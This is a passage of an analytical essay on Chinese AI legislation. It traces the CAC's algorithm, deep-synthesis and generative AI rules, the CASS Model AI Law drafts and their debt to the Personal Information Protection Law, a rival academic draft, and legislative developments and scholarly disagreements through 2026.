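Evidence from elsewhere suggests this was worth investigating. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a research academy under the industry ministry, wrote in the 2024 essays that companies commonly had trouble telling legal duties from ethical ones. They also complained that safety assessments of large AI models overlapped with ethics reviews. Cheng added that small AI firms generally knew little about the rules, so uniform duties could give large companies an advantage. A published survey from the CASS group would have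 helped lawmakers judge how common these problems were.

### The CAC's rules on algorithms and AI

While the Office was still developing these ideas, three sets of CAC rules took effect between 2022 and 2023, each for a particular technology.

The first, which took effect on 1 March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and ranks what people see online. The CAC had published a draft alone in August 2021, but it issued the final version with the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) lists the added agencies first among the changes.

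The rules give users a convenient option to turn recommendations off and let them select or delete the labels a company uses to profile them. They forbid models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, and have special provisions for children, older people, consumers and workers whose shifts or tasks an algorithm assigns. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have to file their algorithms with the authorities and assess their own safety. The final text also added ethics review to companies' internal duties, according to the CAC's commentary *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, translated into English by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

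Several of these provisions address what Zhou Hui would call private power. A worker who gets tasks from an app is in much the same position as the seller on Taobao. Complaints about delivery apps and unfair prices were already widespread, so this overlap does not show that he influenced the text.

The second set, which took effect in January 2023, dealt with "deep synthesis", the official term for technology that generates or alters images, sound, video and text, including deepfakes. Providers have to label synthetic content that might mislead the public, and anyone who uses a tool to alter another person's face or voice needs that person's consent. The first set had dealt mainly with how companies distribute content, and the second extended regulation to how people make it.

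The third set, on generative AI, changed more between draft and adoption. DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* reports that the CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, after ChatGPT had prompted Chinese companies to rush out similar products, and took comments until 10 May. 川島 (Kawashima, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, calls the draft extremely restrictive and notes that it covered AI from development to public service. Kawashima sees the July version as an abrupt turn towards innovation. The official text exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

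*Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin 2023) attributes the revisions to public feedback, but politics probably mattered too. On 28 April, while the consultation was still open, Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo meeting that called for attention to general-purpose AI, a good environment for innovation and the prevention of risks. In published answers to journalists, officials gave this instruction as the first reason for the measures. The CAC approved the text on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed, and issued it in July with the agreement of six other government bodies. Outside experts therefore had little time to change the text through the public consultation, although they could also have advised one of the ministries.

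Companies still had substantial duties. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. In *财经三人谈* (2023), a newspaper discussion of the measures, Li Aijun compared this to a "safe harbour", in which a company that follows the steps escapes liability. The comparison seems generous, because the clause Li quotes lists a provider's duties but does not promise immunity.

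There is no public evidence that any member of the Office advised the CAC on these three sets of rules before it adopted them. Members may well have done so, since scholars often give such advice in confidence.

The Office's documented contribution came afterwards. In his May 2024 essay, Zhou Hui listed the three sets of rules, together with trial measures on ethics review, among China's first steps in governing AI. He thought their low legal rank limited both what they covered and how they could regulate it. Rank matters in practice because a Chinese agency acting on its own authority can set only limited penalties, such as warnings and modest fines, and cannot create a new type of licence. In the same collection, Han Xuzhi, a Shanghai law scholar, pointed out that the CAC's remit also limits its rules to online services, so they do not deal with AI products such as self-driving cars and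 surgical robots.

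## What the earlier work gave to the draft AI law, and what lawmakers did with it, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 the State Council published its legislative plan for the year, which included preparations to submit a draft AI law to the NPC Standing Committee. On 15 August a CASS research group under Zhou Hui released the Model AI Law. There is no public evidence that any state body commissioned it, although the timing makes it look like an official assignment. According to Webster's introduction to the DigiChina forum, the group offered the draft as a reference for legislative work. *The making of an Artificial Intelligence Law* (2024), the European Chinese Law Research Hub's interview with the drafters, describes the work as part of a government-funded research project under CASS. The drafters said they had kept in constant communication with regulators, but did not name any agency that had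 asked for a draft.

Unlike Zhou Hanhua's team in 2005, Zhou Hui's group did not depend on an official sponsor, but no ministry was responsible for taking its draft further.

The drafters told the Hub that they had incorporated the CAC's existing rules, such as the duty to label AI-generated content, into the draft. They compared those rules to "patches" and their own law to a "tailored suit". They said less about what they drew from earlier work at the Institute or from data protection law, so readers have to infer most of those links from the text.

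### A single regulator

Article 12 of the draft would create a National AI Office, responsible for both developing and managing AI, with counterparts in the provinces and larger cities. The office would write rules, organise standards and audits, handle complaints and investigate offences.

Zhou Hui explained in his May 2024 essay that he wanted to avoid "nine dragons governing the water", a Chinese expression for several authorities regulating the same thing. He did not mention privacy law there, but Mingli Shi noted in the DigiChina forum that Zhou Hanhua had argued for a new personal data agency out of a similar concern. Lawmakers did not create that agency. The PIPL made the CAC the coordinator, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others kept their own areas of responsibility.

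Shi concluded that a National AI Office would need its own powers of investigation and enforcement, and that lawmakers would also have to limit the powers of existing agencies. The draft gives the office these powers but hardly limits those of other agencies. It directs other departments to cooperate according to their respective responsibilities, which would leave the CAC in charge of online content and the market regulator in charge of monopolies. The new agency might then be just one more authority. Another contributor, Qiheng Chen, asked which harms from AI are so new that existing laws and regulators cannot deal with them. The draft does not identify these harms, which makes it hard to say where the agency's authority should end.

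In 2014 Li Honglei warned about a single regulator for both the internet's technology and its content, and that warning applies here too. Article 14 forbids AI from generating content that incites subversion or damages the national image, so the agency that licensed AI systems would also help decide what they could generate.

### Duties for foundation model developers

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other companies can adapt for their own products. Article 43 gives the developers of these models special duties, most of which closely match the PIPL's duties for large platforms.

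| Large platforms (PIPL, Article 58) | Foundation model developers (Model AI Law, Article 43) |
|---|---|
| Set up an independent body, mainly of outsiders, to supervise the protection of personal information | Set up an independent body, mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development |
| Write open, fair and impartial rules for businesses on the platform | Write open, fair and impartial rules for those who use the model |
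| Stop serving businesses that seriously break the law on personal information | Take steps such as ending service to developers and providers that seriously break the AI law |
| Publish regular social responsibility reports on personal information | Publish a social responsibility report every year |

The Chinese wording is so similar that the group almost certainly worked from the PIPL. The influence of Zhou Hui's theory of private power is less certain, because the drafters did not use the term "private power" in their interview with the Hub. They did say that users are at a disadvantage and that the law should "bridge the power disparity" between users and AI companies. The theory also suits foundation models, since a company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model depends on the model's developer much as a seller depends on Taobao. Chen described such developers as "gate-keepers".

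Article 14 bans companies from using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms to compete unfairly. This phrase comes from the CAC's generative AI measures of July 2023, although it resembles the three sources of private power in Zhou Hui's theory.

Article 43 also gives developers more of the power it is meant to restrain. A developer has to cut off customers that seriously break the law, so in practice it would often be the first to judge whether a customer has done so. The article gives customers no way to appeal the decision.

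The duties also lack a threshold. The PIPL's duties apply only to platforms with very many users and complex businesses, whereas Article 43 covers every developer of a foundation model, a term the draft does not define. A university laboratory that released a model free of charge might therefore need an outside supervisory board. Chen pointed out that the draft had no separate provision for open-source models, which often come from researchers who cannot afford ongoing compliance work. The second version added one that reduced liability for those who provide free, open-source AI.

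### Fines and compliance

The penalties in Article 61 closely follow those in the PIPL. Under both texts, a company that refuses to correct a breach can be fined up to 1 million yuan, and the staff responsible between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. In serious cases the company's maximum fine rises to 50 million yuan or a share of the previous year's revenue, which is 5% in the PIPL and 4% in the draft. The PIPL also lets regulators temporarily bar the people responsible from senior posts, but Article 61 does not.

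Several other provisions in the draft have counterparts in the PIPL. Foreign companies must appoint a representative in China, and a company sued for harm must prove that it was not at fault. Hunter Dorwart thought companies could handle some of the new duties, such as impact assessments and record-keeping, through their existing data protection programmes. He expected more trouble from overlapping filings and security assessments, and from contracts that would have to divide liability under two sets of legal roles.

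The penalty clauses also contain what look like numbering mistakes, so officials could not have copied them unchanged. Article 61 punishes breaches of Articles 34 to 51. This leaves out Article 33, which requires safety tests before release, but includes Article 51, which lists the regulator's own tasks. The fine for working without a permit refers to Article 32, which lets the public ask the regulator questions.

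The draft is stricter than the PIPL on audits, because Article 46 requires one at least every two years. Article 69 comes closer to Zhou Hanhua's principle of incentive compatibility. If a company breaks the law but its compliance system passes an evaluation, the regulator treats the breach as minor and does not punish it. In criminal cases, prosecutors may decide not to charge the company. The drafters explained this system to the Hub as a way to promote AI development and did not mention Zhou. It gives companies a reason to invest in compliance, but the exemption from administrative penalties has no exception for serious harm.

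### The negative list

The draft's main new feature is a negative list of AI products and services. Companies would need a permit before they developed or provided anything on the list. Applicants would have to be entities registered in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and the regulator would normally have 45 days to decide. Providers of everything else would only have to file some information within ten working days of launch.

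The draft does not include the list. It directs the regulator to consider how important an AI system is to the economy and society, and how much harm could result if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it. Shi and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation that led the English translation, both complained in the DigiChina forum that this left the main question unanswered. Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology.

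Another problem is that the test closely follows the wording that China's Data Security Law of 2021 uses to rank data by importance. That wording suits data, where the main dangers are theft and tampering. But an AI system can also do harm when nobody has attacked or misused it, for example by giving bad medical advice, and the test does not mention this.

Zhou Hui defended the list in 2024 on grounds of predictability. He argued that AI changes quickly, and that if the law sorted systems into risk grades with unclear boundaries, companies would find it harder to plan and would spend more on compliance. With a list, a company at least knows whether it needs a permit. The draft supports his argument to some extent, because the regulator would have to publish the list six months before the law took effect. But his argument is about the form of the rule and does not help a regulator decide what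 to put on the list.

The first version was also open to Ge's objection to the 2005 privacy draft, that registering everyone would overwhelm regulators with paperwork. In the second version, Zhou Hui's group limited filing to providers above a certain number of users and exempted those who only do research. This was a sensible answer to Ge's objection, though the drafters may not have had it in mind.

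### Later versions and a rival draft

The group published version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in June 2025. By the second version, it had 20 members, including people from industry, government research institutions and international organisations. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists 30 authors. Five of those names also appear on *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, a comparison of Chinese AI law proposals by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. Their affiliations there include universities in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Guangzhou, a technology company and a state information centre. Among other changes, version 3.0 added protection for whistleblowers and more help for small companies.

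In March 2024, a rival group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law released its own draft, written by scholars from seven universities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* and called it a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI law, but the draft has no more official standing than the CASS text.

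The two drafts differ most clearly on permits. Zhang's group would impose extra duties on "critical AI", which she defined in 2024 as AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of ability. According to Wang and colleagues, developers would not need approval before starting work, and the heavier duties would begin only once a system was designated critical. This is easier on companies, but a regulator might learn about a dangerous system only after its release. Zhang's categories still give a regulator more guidance than the CASS draft does.

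### The legislative plans

The State Council listed a draft AI law again in its 2024 plan. The legislature was more cautious, and its plan for that year listed only "projects" on the healthy development of AI, under preparatory work. It did not schedule an AI bill for 2025 either. Changhao Wei found no meaningful news of the law in that year's committee reports, as he wrote in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

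CGTN (2026) reported that the Standing Committee promised in March 2026 to strengthen its research on AI legislation. The Standing Committee and the State Council published their new plans on 11 May, and Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes both. The State Council said it would speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee again listed AI as a preparatory project, told the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, and said it would arrange a review depending on circumstances. The State Council's wording is more urgent than before but less specific, because "comprehensive legislation" need not mean a single AI law.

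The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has since been more definite. On 31 July its spokesman referred to the AI Law by name and promised to speed up work on it, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). After another of the agency's press conferences in November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported a similar commitment and noted that China still had no unified national AI law. Two days after that report, the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Neither the State Council nor the legislature appears to have published an AI bill by early December 2026.

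### Narrower rules

Lawmakers have meanwhile put AI provisions into other laws. In October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI that took effect in January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research, computing power and training data, and to improving ethical rules and safety supervision. The article sets general policy but does not create a permit system or a new regulator. In August 2026 the Standing Committee began reviewing changes to the Road Traffic Safety Law that include a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

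The industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review on 3 April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes a full translation. Organisations whose AI work raises ethical risks must submit it to an ethics committee, which normally has 30 days to decide. Three kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts:

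- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are risks to safety or health

This list is weak evidence of the group's influence. It looks like a small negative list, and ethics review was the subject of the CASS project behind the Model AI Law, but China's general ethics review measures of 2023 already required expert review for similar AI projects. The new measures address companies' complaints about the older system. Small organisations can use an outside service centre if they have no adequate committee, and a project can skip the second review if another AI approval already covers ethics. The division of authority is the opposite of what Zhou Hui wanted, since the science ministry coordinates, the industry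 ministry leads on AI and other departments supervise their own sectors.

Another low-ranking measure, issued by the CAC and four other agencies in April 2026, regulated AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional relationships) and banned virtual partners for minors. Roeingh (2026) reports in *Love, Simulated* that Alibaba closed its companion service on the day the rules took effect in July. ByteDance gave users of Doubao, an app with roughly 345 million monthly users, three months to move their data before deletion. The maximum fine was 200,000 yuan, a tiny amount for such companies, but regulators could also suspend a service. Zhou Hui's complaint about the low rank of China's AI rules is therefore right about fines, but companies may obey such rules anyway.

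### Disagreement at the Institute

The Institute's scholars disagree about whether China needs a single AI law now. Zhou Hui has continued to argue for comprehensive legislation. Zhou Hanhua argued in 2024 for starting with small, quick rules of lower rank, according to Wang Yi's *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026).

Wang, an editor at the Institute, favours a dedicated AI law with trust as its purpose, because efficiency, safety and innovation all depend on trust. Companies that fear leaks spend heavily on keeping data separate, users hesitate to adopt services they suspect of discrimination, and regulators who trust nobody require strict approval in advance. A law can create trust by making responsibilities predictable and giving people a remedy when something goes wrong. Scholars have been debating how much weight to give each of the three aims, but she thinks this is the wrong starting question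 because they cannot settle it while the technology changes so fast.

Her practical proposals are more familiar. High-risk algorithms would have to be filed and substantively reviewed, while ordinary ones could be filed after launch. People affected by a high-risk system would get an explanation they could understand and use to challenge the decision. Regulators would measure public trust through surveys, complaints and outside assessments, and supervise trusted companies more lightly.

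This last idea is the weakest. Wang recognises that people may distrust a system that meets safety standards, but they may also trust a dangerous one, especially if it is pleasant to use. A company could then earn lighter supervision through good publicity. Relying on trust would also leave the old argument about safety and innovation unresolved, because lawmakers would still have to decide how much delay and expense a substantive review was worth.

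Zhi Zhenfeng, another researcher at the Institute, took a position closer to Zhou Hanhua's in his July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. He wanted rules for particular sectors first, since a law that tried to cover every industry might contain little but general principles. He thought a unified law should wait for a better understanding of how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. It is not obvious when that understanding would be sufficient, so lawmakers could cite these conditions for years as reasons to delay. However, Zhi agreed with Zhou Hui that some of the CAC's rules, such as those on algorithm filing and safety assessment, should eventually move into higher-ranking law.
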